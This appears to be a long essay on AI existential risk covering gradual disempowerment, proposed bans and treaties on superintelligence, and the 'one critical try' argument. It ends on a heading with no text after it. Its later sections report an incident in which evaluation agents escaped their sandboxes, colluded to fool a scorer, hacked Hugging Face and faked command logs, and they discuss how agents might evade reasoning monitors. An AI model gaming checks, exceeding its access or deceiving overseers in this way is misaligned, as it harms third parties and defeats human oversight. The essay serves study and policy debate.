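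This would fail only if AI systems came to own capital or managed it against their owners' interests. Suppose the law let them own property, and they began with 1% of all wealth. If their wealth grew by 10% a year and people's by 5%, they would own half of everything after about 99 years. A law against AIs owning property would prevent this, and competition doesn't obviously push countries to repeal it, because a person can let an AI invest freely and still keep the profits.

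Ownership, however, protects only people who own something. The poorer half of American households hold less than 5% of the country's household wealth, and most of the world's people have even less. They would depend on redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution puts the whole burden on the state, which would no longer need its citizens. Property rights also depend on the state to enforce them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but in such an economy nearly everybody would be like a pensioner, with nothing to fall back on if their income stopped.

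The treatment of pensioners makes the prospect look less bleak. They do little paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote, and votes count equally whether or not the voter is useful to anybody. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because today's pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and because people staff the courts and armies that make governments respect elections.

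Formal powers can also become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say over them. But the crown lost its power through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and it took another revolution to remove James II. This history suggests that people in power usually see threats to it and resist.

The rough notes draw a similar conclusion about the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies. These people could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The notes therefore rate the disempowerment of *everyone*, even if AI systems do what they are told, as about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power in a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That is a guess, but the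 reasoning seems sound to me. But if a few hundred people permanently ruled everyone else, with machines to enforce their orders, many would call that an existential catastrophe too.

Another argument in the notes is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from AI. It does, but the Chinese imports were also a gradual problem. Assistance for displaced workers had existed for four decades when the imports surged, and economists were measuring the damage as it happened, yet the exposed towns had not recovered by 2019.

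### Ordinary harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes another way for job losses to become part of an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence turning against people, and accumulative if many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. People who separate social risks from existential ones usually have only the decisive kind in mind.

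Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments have proposed a universal basic income, but it falls short because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. Faked videos have destroyed trust in the news, surveillance has spread, and hackers have found new ways in through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrusted governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

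In this scenario, unemployment contributes to deaths indirectly by making the cyberattack harder to cope with, much as a long illness can make an infection fatal. The scenario differs from gradual disempowerment, which could happen without an economic crash, even during a boom.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisation by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which went from a local outbreak to a global emergency within months. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly. But world output was above its earlier level by the end of 2021, so the pandemic provides little evidence that the damage lasts. An accumulative catastrophe has to be irreversible to count as existential, and the scenario includes irreversible damage but no explanation of what would prevent the survivors from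 rebuilding.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic, and proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for a banking crisis. This is sensible, but nobody yet knows which measurements would show that a society was close to collapse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises both accounts for including only the feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. Historically, people who felt threatened by a technology have organised, gone on strike and changed the law, and they often react to what they expect before it happens. The trade evidence supports this. Leibenluft describes a study of the 2004 US election in which Yotam Margalit found that voters punished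 the party in power more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other lost jobs, and that the effect was stronger where officials had rejected more applications for assistance.

Such resistance makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it isn't necessarily safe. Jedlička expects that the mere prospect of very powerful AI could set off a major social upheaval, and calls this a "social singularity". A society that fought over AI early might keep control of it, or might damage itself in the way Kasirzadeh describes. Strikes and elections work best while employers and governments still need people, so late resistance would be less effective.

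I think both routes are possible, and that gradual disempowerment is the more plausible, at least if it affects most people rather than everyone. Neither depends on an undecidable question or a system that is uncontrollable in principle. The obvious defences are taxes, wider ownership, fair elections and limits on what governments and companies may hand over to machines, which are the same kinds of measures that premise 4 relies on for ordinary harms. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the process, but that people can still intervene.

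A defender of the argument could reply that it concerns only the loss of control of a superintelligence, which is a different danger from job displacement. This reply is fair, but it gives up the claim that existential risk from AI as such differs in kind from ordinary harm. Some existential risks would then have ordinary remedies, while bias in risk scores has no complete remedy. Whether a remedy is available can also change over time. A government can pass a tax on AI while it still needs its citizens, but once it no longer needs them, they may have no way to make it do so.

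## Banning superintelligence by law and treaty

Even if people can't control a superintelligence, they can choose not to build one. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban because he thinks control is impossible. But a ban is a law, and a worldwide ban is a treaty, so his remedy is one of the tools that, under premise 4, are only for ordinary harms. If such a ban could work, existential risk from AI would be a legal and diplomatic problem, though perhaps a very hard one.

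### Three proposals

On 22 October 2025, more than 700 public figures, including Geoffrey Hinton and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon, called for an end to the pursuit of superintelligence, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). Their Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute, soon had over 50,000 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably, and until there is strong public support, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

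This condition lets people sign without agreeing on whether control is possible. Someone who thinks the problem is unsolved but solvable can expect the ban to end one day, while Yampolskiy would expect it to last forever. The Statement doesn't define superintelligence or explain how anyone would enforce the ban.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fill in those details with a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which doubts that anyone will solve alignment in time. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join. Because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, the draft limits the computing used for training, measured by the number of arithmetical operations.

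- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is forbidden.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller training runs need no approval.

Anyone who owns a chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so small owners could do little harm.

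The draft also forbids research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the inspectors. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments would monitor the research through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The restrictions might last for decades.

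The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would apply only in the United States. According to Stan (*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026), the bill would permanently ban any AI that outperforms people in most cognitive tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compare these punishments to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

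The Act goes further by banning any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

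### Bans that catch existing AI

The main objection to the precursor list is that today's models already have some of these traits. Reason points out that the bill's own sponsors said in a press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Scher and colleagues add that current models sometimes lie to their users, which would count as deceiving people. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but read literally, it seems to outlaw most of the leading ones. It would also punish reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

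Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes a more general objection in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He argues that no clear test separates a superintelligence from current AI, or research that leads to one from research that doesn't, so an effective ban would have to stop all AI research. The MIRI draft largely accepts this. It counts operations because they are easier to measure than intelligence, and it deliberately sets the limit low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit. The draft would let people keep using those models but not retrain them extensively.

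A limit on computing power is a reliable check only while dangerous systems need a lot of it, because it would not detect a system built with a new method that needed much less.

The limit would forbid harmless systems that have real value. Kaplan mentions vaccines, and self-driving cars that could prevent most of the million or more road deaths a year. The draft would allow exemptions for medical AI and self-driving cars, but it would still forbid general systems that might have helped with both. Kaplan also objects that a data centre seen from a satellite might be streaming films or processing shopping orders. That is a good argument against relying on satellites, and a reason for the draft to put inspectors inside the buildings.

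Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for an AI agency, opposed the Sanders–Casar plan before its full text appeared. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he argues that a permanent ban by one country is too broad and guarantees that the United States will fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need only about six months to catch up during an American pause. The Act would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would apply even before any were reached.

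Marcus prefers a rule proposed by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Developers could build more powerful general systems only after demonstrating to an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align and control them. The rule would give companies a reason to work on safety. If control is impossible, no company could meet the condition, and the rule would amount to a permanent ban without anyone having to settle in advance whether control is possible.

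Any of these bans would give governments more power to watch people. The MIRI draft would have them track chips and monitor researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that a controllable superintelligence would be worse, because it might leave perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. That comparison is fair if the monitoring is temporary, but less convincing if the ban, and so the monitoring, has to last forever.

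### A two-country game

How hard it would be to agree on a ban depends partly on what governments believe about controlling superintelligence. Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build one. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first.

| A | B | If it can be controlled | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Builds | Refrains | 4, 1 | −100, −100 |
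| Refrains | Builds | 1, 4 | −100, −100 |
| Builds | Builds | 2, 2 | −100, −100 |

If a superintelligence can be controlled, country A does better by building one, whatever country B does. A's payoff is 4 instead of 3 if B refrains, and 2 instead of 1 if B builds. B is in the same position, so both build and get 2 each, though both would have got 3 by refraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The countries could agree to refrain, but each would then gain by secretly breaking the agreement.

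If a superintelligence cannot be controlled and both countries know it, neither can gain by building one, even by cheating on a treaty. When B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and −100 by building. When B builds, A gets −100 either way. A would therefore lose nothing by building if it were certain that B would build, but it should refrain if there is any chance that B will refrain. A shared belief that control is impossible is thus the most helpful one for diplomacy, even though it sounds the most hopeless to an engineer.

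Governments are more likely to be unsure. Suppose countries A and B both think there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence can't be controlled. If B refrains, A can expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 100 = −6.4 from building, compared with 3 from refraining. If B builds, A can expect −8.2 from building and −9.1 from refraining. Each country then wants to do what the other does, and trust becomes the main problem. A should refrain if it sees at least a 9% chance that B will. If both put the chance of uncontrollability at only 1%, A should refrain only if it is at least 96% sure that B will.

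Disagreement can undo all this. Suppose A still believes in the 10% chance, but B is certain that a superintelligence can be controlled. B will build one regardless of what A does. A knows this, so its best response is to build one too, even though it is more worried than B.

A treaty with penalties could still deter B. B gains one point by cheating while its partner refrains, so if inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, a penalty of more than two points is enough. But the penalty has to be imposed before B builds a superintelligence, because other countries might be unable to punish a country that already controlled one.

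These results depend on the payoffs. In the table, falling behind a rival with a controlled superintelligence lowers a country's payoff by only two points, to 1. A government that expected to be conquered might put that payoff at −90. At a 10% chance of uncontrollability, refraining would then make sense only if the government were at least 90% sure that its rival would also refrain, instead of 9%.

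The model also leaves out companies, other countries and mistakes. Its most serious omission is probably that AI just short of superintelligence would be very valuable, and nobody knows at what level AI becomes dangerous. Two governments that feared superintelligence might still push their systems closer to it and pass that level by accident.

### The ozone treaty and the nuclear treaty

Governments have agreed to give up dangerous technologies before, with varying success. Every member of the United Nations is a party to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and similar gases and has eliminated about 99% of the substances it originally covered. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built them too.

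Detection was easier for CFCs because the gases end up in the air, where anyone can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that one of them was declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. After Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, emissions fell again. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have to look inside particular buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, but before 1991 it missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a country it was inspecting.

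At best, AI resembles the nuclear case. Data centres with 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the speeds they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would exceed the permitted limit in about 12 days. Research is even harder to detect, because a new training method can fit on a memory stick.

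CFCs also had good substitutes. Refrigerators that used other gases worked just as well, so buyers lost almost nothing. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear electricity, and some were protected by an ally's weapons, but many governments considered these worse than having their own weapons. Narrow AI could replace a superintelligence for some purposes, such as reading scans, but not for doing all scientific research or winning a war.

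The Montreal Protocol and the NPT also created different incentives. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it and set up a fund to help poorer members pay for the change. Cheating on it gained a country only some cheap gas, whereas a country that cheats on the NPT gains a weapon that may deter an invasion. The NPT also lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, which others resent. A ban on superintelligence would be fairer in this respect because nobody has superintelligence yet, though the United States would be giving up its lead.

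The NPT has still probably done a lot of good. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But an AI treaty might need a better record, because the world has so far survived the NPT's four failures, whereas a single uncontrollable superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues accept this, so their draft requires members to help stop outsiders, or at least not to get in the way.

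### Where governments stood in late 2026

No major power had adopted a ban by early December 2026, and Sanders and Casar's bill had not become law. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He hoped some Republicans would support it in the next Congress.

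President Donald Trump was the largest obstacle. In September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In the game's terms, he was talking as if a superintelligence would obey whoever built it, and a treaty that depends on American leadership cannot start from that position.

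Some company leaders sounded more like the undecided countries. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Such statements commit the companies to little while the condition is unmet, but they suggest that verification could change what companies are willing to do.

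International commitments were much weaker than a ban. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Two weeks later UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported, though he can't compel them to do so.

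### Whether agreement is hopeless

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count a worldwide ban among the ways humanity might survive, but they also give the main reason to doubt it. AI development is a race that no single competitor can stop. A ban would need the whole world to agree, but each country and company stands to benefit from more advanced AI. Events in late 2026 fit this description well.

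No theorem shows that governments can't agree to ban superintelligence. The forecast that they won't assumes that they will go on seeing the benefits as larger than the danger, which could change. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban, and something like this has already begun. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident that came to light in July, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to the internet and worked together to evade restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors announced their bill within about two months. Neither the incident nor the bill changed American policy, though a worse accident might, if people survived it.

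If agreement on a ban proves impossible, the cause will be rivalry, mistrust and a belief that one's own side can win. These are the usual reasons treaties fail, and they have also slowed action on climate change. They would make the risk extremely serious without making it a new kind of problem.

### Whether a ban can last

Reaching an agreement may be easier than keeping it for a century. The 1,000 hidden chips that would pass the MIRI limit in 12 days would need about 32 years for a training run a thousand times larger, so at first they couldn't train the largest models. But Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. If that continued, the computing needed would fall a thousandfold in a little over six years, and the hidden chips could then train an equally capable model in 12 days.

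The draft therefore depends heavily on its ban on research. If the ban slowed the improvement in methods from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.2, the same change would take about 38 years. That might be long enough to learn a great deal about alignment, but the delay would still be temporary. A single discovery can also shorten it by several years. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

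Cheaper chips would make a ban harder to enforce. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $31,000 after ten years and less than $2,000 after twenty. Governments would then have to inspect ordinary homes, allow larger unmonitored clusters, or limit what chip factories make. The last option is the most practical, because few companies can make advanced chips. But it would hold back the whole computer industry, and every government would have to maintain the limits beyond the lifetimes of the people who signed the treaty.

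Neither a ban nor control can meet Yampolskiy's demand for complete safety, but a ban's supporters can answer that its failures are easier to recover from. If inspectors find a secret data centre and shut it down before it produces anything dangerous, the ban continues. They need only stop each violation before it succeeds. This is a good reason to prefer a ban to an untested method of control, but inspection gets harder as building superintelligence takes less computing power and inspectors have less time to find violations.

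## Having only one chance to get it right

Many of those who most fear extinction from AI worry more that humanity couldn't recover from a failure than that the problem has no solution. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers, states that none of it is about anything being "impossible in principle". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) takes a similar position. It gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it.

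### The first critical try

Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work in practice. With it, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea is the ReLU, a unit from which many neural networks are built. Although the ReLU is extremely simple, the field took decades to find, test and adopt it. In the meantime, most researchers used the sigmoid, a more complicated unit that works much worse in networks with many layers.

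He expects alignment researchers to have neither the time nor the failed experiments that such discoveries usually take. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Above some level of ability, an AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone. One of his examples is an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something more intelligent than itself on computers it has hacked.
2. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems, but alignment has to work the first time somebody runs a system above that level. He calls this the first critical try.
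3. If it fails, nobody survives to correct the mistake.
4. There is also a deadline, because he expects five other developers to reach the dangerous level within two years of the first.
5. People solve very hard problems when they get many tries, and are much less likely to solve them in one.

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of working. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With a single attempt, the chance is 10%, although the problem is just as solvable.

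The deadline makes this worse because each developer faces a critical try of its own. If six developers each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is only about 53%. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the first aligned system would have to be powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a misaligned one. His example of the power required is an AI that could destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he doesn't recommend doing this. In 2022 he thought an agreement among the leading developers would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. MIRI's later draft treaty is meant to restrict both.

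Yampolskiy demands complete safety, while Yudkowsky would accept a powerful, useful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The fact that people live with imperfect aircraft and dams therefore doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who thinks current methods won't meet even his lower standard.

The argument goes back to a 2002 paper on existential risks, in which Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can't manage these risks by trial and error, because they would have no opportunity to learn from the error. Societies have usually dealt with new dangers by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and then changing the rules. Steam boilers, for example, exploded for decades while engineers and governments learned enough to settle on safety standards. Bostrom concluded that existential risks require foresight and a willingness to pay for prevention before anything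 has gone wrong. Yudkowsky also predicts that foresight about AI won't be good enough.

### Solvable and recoverable

Whether a problem has a solution is a separate question from whether people could recover from failing to solve it. Yampolskiy disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether there is a solution, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", disagree with Yudkowsky about whether people could recover.

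| | People could recover from a failure | People could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| **A solution exists** | Stopping a program from crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor place advanced AI here. | Deflecting a large asteroid. Yudkowsky and MIRI place superintelligence here. |
| **No solution exists, even in principle** | Making a risk score fair in every sense when base rates differ. | Escaping vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light. Yampolskiy places superintelligence here. |

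Irreversibility distinguishes existential AI risk from ordinary engineering and legal problems better than unsolvability does. By this standard, biased risk scores are an ordinary problem, despite the impossibility theorems about them. Irreversibility also explains why people can tolerate a rate of error in a courtroom that they could not tolerate in a superintelligence. Nobody has proved that control is impossible, and this distinction doesn't require such a proof.

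However, this distinction holds partly by definition. An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss, so every existential risk, including asteroids and the worst pandemics, leaves only one chance to get it right. The distinction therefore doesn't separate AI from those dangers, and it leaves open whether a failure of advanced AI would be permanent and come without a usable warning.

Irreversible harm is also common in ordinary life. Nobody can bring back the victims of an air crash, but investigators find the cause and later flights are safer. As with the risk scores, the important difference is whether anyone is left to apply the lesson.

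Having only one chance doesn't make failure certain. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded in January 2022 on its way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, too far away for a repair crew. More than 300 parts had no backup, and all of them worked. Its engineers had only one chance to unfold it in space, but they had spent years testing the parts. They also understood the physics well and didn't have to guard against the telescope resisting them, as the developers of an advanced AI might.

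### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there will ever be a first critical try of the kind Yudkowsky describes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took about 40 years to raise productivity because factories first had to change their layout and ways of working. They expect AI to spread over decades too. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in at most 3.5% of working hours.

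Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand testing on real roads only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust AI in the same gradual way, letting it make major decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would switch it off and redesign it long before putting a similar system in charge of anything important.

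They also think people can keep AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power even as it becomes more capable. Operators can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. None of these measures requires solving alignment first, and they regard deception by AI as an engineering problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers could measure the asteroid's path years before any impact, while nobody has an equally good way to measure what a future AI will do once it can overpower people. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues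 against giving speculative risks a low priority and disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment.

Slow adoption restrains companies and hospitals but not attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) and rely instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand an attack and recover. An AI system that escaped from its developer wouldn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it either. The 2025 essay assumed that most of the risk came from using AI rather than developing it, and events in July 2026 tested that assumption.

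### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each requires an AI agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. There were 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how its agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

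OpenAI meant to keep each agent in a sandbox, cut off from the internet and from other agents. But the agents could install software from a shared internal store, and they discovered they could leave messages for one another there. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three people to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

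Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had gathered from a published paper that the scorer would also check whether they had found it in the intended way. Hundreds therefore worked together on ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They used previously unknown security flaws and passwords left exposed on the internet to gain control of servers in several of the company's clusters. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had found the flag.

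Agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most joined in anyway. A few refused, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". The investigators found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that the incident supports their expectation of gradual change, since the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. They also say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's findings partly support this. Before the attack, the company was monitoring models' reasoning in many training runs, but not in these tests. It found that the monitoring system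 it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Other facts count against Kapoor and Narayanan's view. The attack happened during testing, so slow adoption gave no protection. They admit that they paid too little attention to the dangers of development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

OpenAI also failed to learn from several smaller errors. Trial and error depends on people recognising an error when they see one, and its staff repeatedly didn't. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an alert in June did not stop the evaluation either. In early July, the agents overloaded the software store, and rebuilding it happened to erase the message board. But the people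 leading the repair didn't know how important the board was, and the agents soon set up another. OpenAI noticed the later activity only on 19 July, eight days after the agents had begun running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws a much darker conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually control its AI development.

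"Halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is. The agents were trying to get a better score and showed little sign of a long-term plan. Cotra argues more convincingly that this could be the last warning everyone can see. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, but a later group might hide better.

### What changed afterwards

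OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused one kind of training on its latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. When the monitoring system raises a severe alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also training models to report that a task is impossible instead of looking for a way to cheat.

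Governments also responded, with inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general listed in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues object to the word "rogue" because it draws attention away from the managers who decided how to run the tests. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share security tools, though Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as mostly a lobbying effort.

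These responses support the claim that institutions adapt, but they are weaker than what follows an air crash. American crash investigators have a legal right to examine the wreckage and question the airline. The outside investigators at OpenAI had six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes criticism of the reports' narrow scope, which left out the agents' earlier escapes and their intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

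### Whether the lessons carry over

In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. Part of its guidance software came from the weaker Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but that record covered only Ariane 4's flight conditions. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and a number became too large for the space the program reserved for it.

Yudkowsky expects something similar with AI. Developers have to train a system under conditions where its mistakes are survivable, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to conditions where they are not. Some kinds of misbehaviour may also appear only when they would succeed. For example, a cashier who would steal only if certain of getting away with it will look honest for years while working under a camera.

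One problem Yudkowsky expected at the superintelligent level was an AI that deliberately looks better aligned than it is. He reasons that if this problem appears about as early as the average one, half of the problems of superintelligence will appear only after it does. The agents of July 2026 were already faking records to deceive a scorer, which is a simple form of this behaviour. By his reasoning, people may therefore have already seen early forms of about half the problems, which is better than he feared. But the estimate of half assumes that nothing is known about where this problem falls in the order, and the true share could be far higher or lower.

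Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that progress comes in small steps, so each system will resemble the last one tested. This makes the last safe test more informative, but it doesn't remove the first critical try. If AI ever becomes able to kill everyone, some system will be the first that can, even if it is only slightly more capable than the one before. A small gain in ability can also make a large difference to what a system can do, just as being able to jump 3.1 metres instead of 2.9 lets a person cross a three-metre ditch.

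Some lessons should carry over to stronger models better than others. Rules about who may stop a test, and how quickly, depend mainly on people and should remain useful as long as those people get accurate information. Reading a model's reasoning is less dependable, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. Großmann also cites evidence that training models against a monitor that reads their reasoning can encourage them to conceal what they are doing.

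Repairs can also make tests less informative. Suppose a system has 100 faults, and developers find and fix 90 of them. The system is much safer, but the remaining ten are the faults their tests miss, so further good results on the same tests reveal little about them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. METR's judgement that Anthropic's models were safe mainly because of their limited abilities supports this warning.

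Yudkowsky sees a partial remedy in provoking the later problems early, in systems too weak to do much damage. The British institute's escape tests attempt this. But he warns that researchers would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work in more capable systems. Nobody knows how far they can succeed, but there is no proof that they must fail.

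### Problems that only looked impossible

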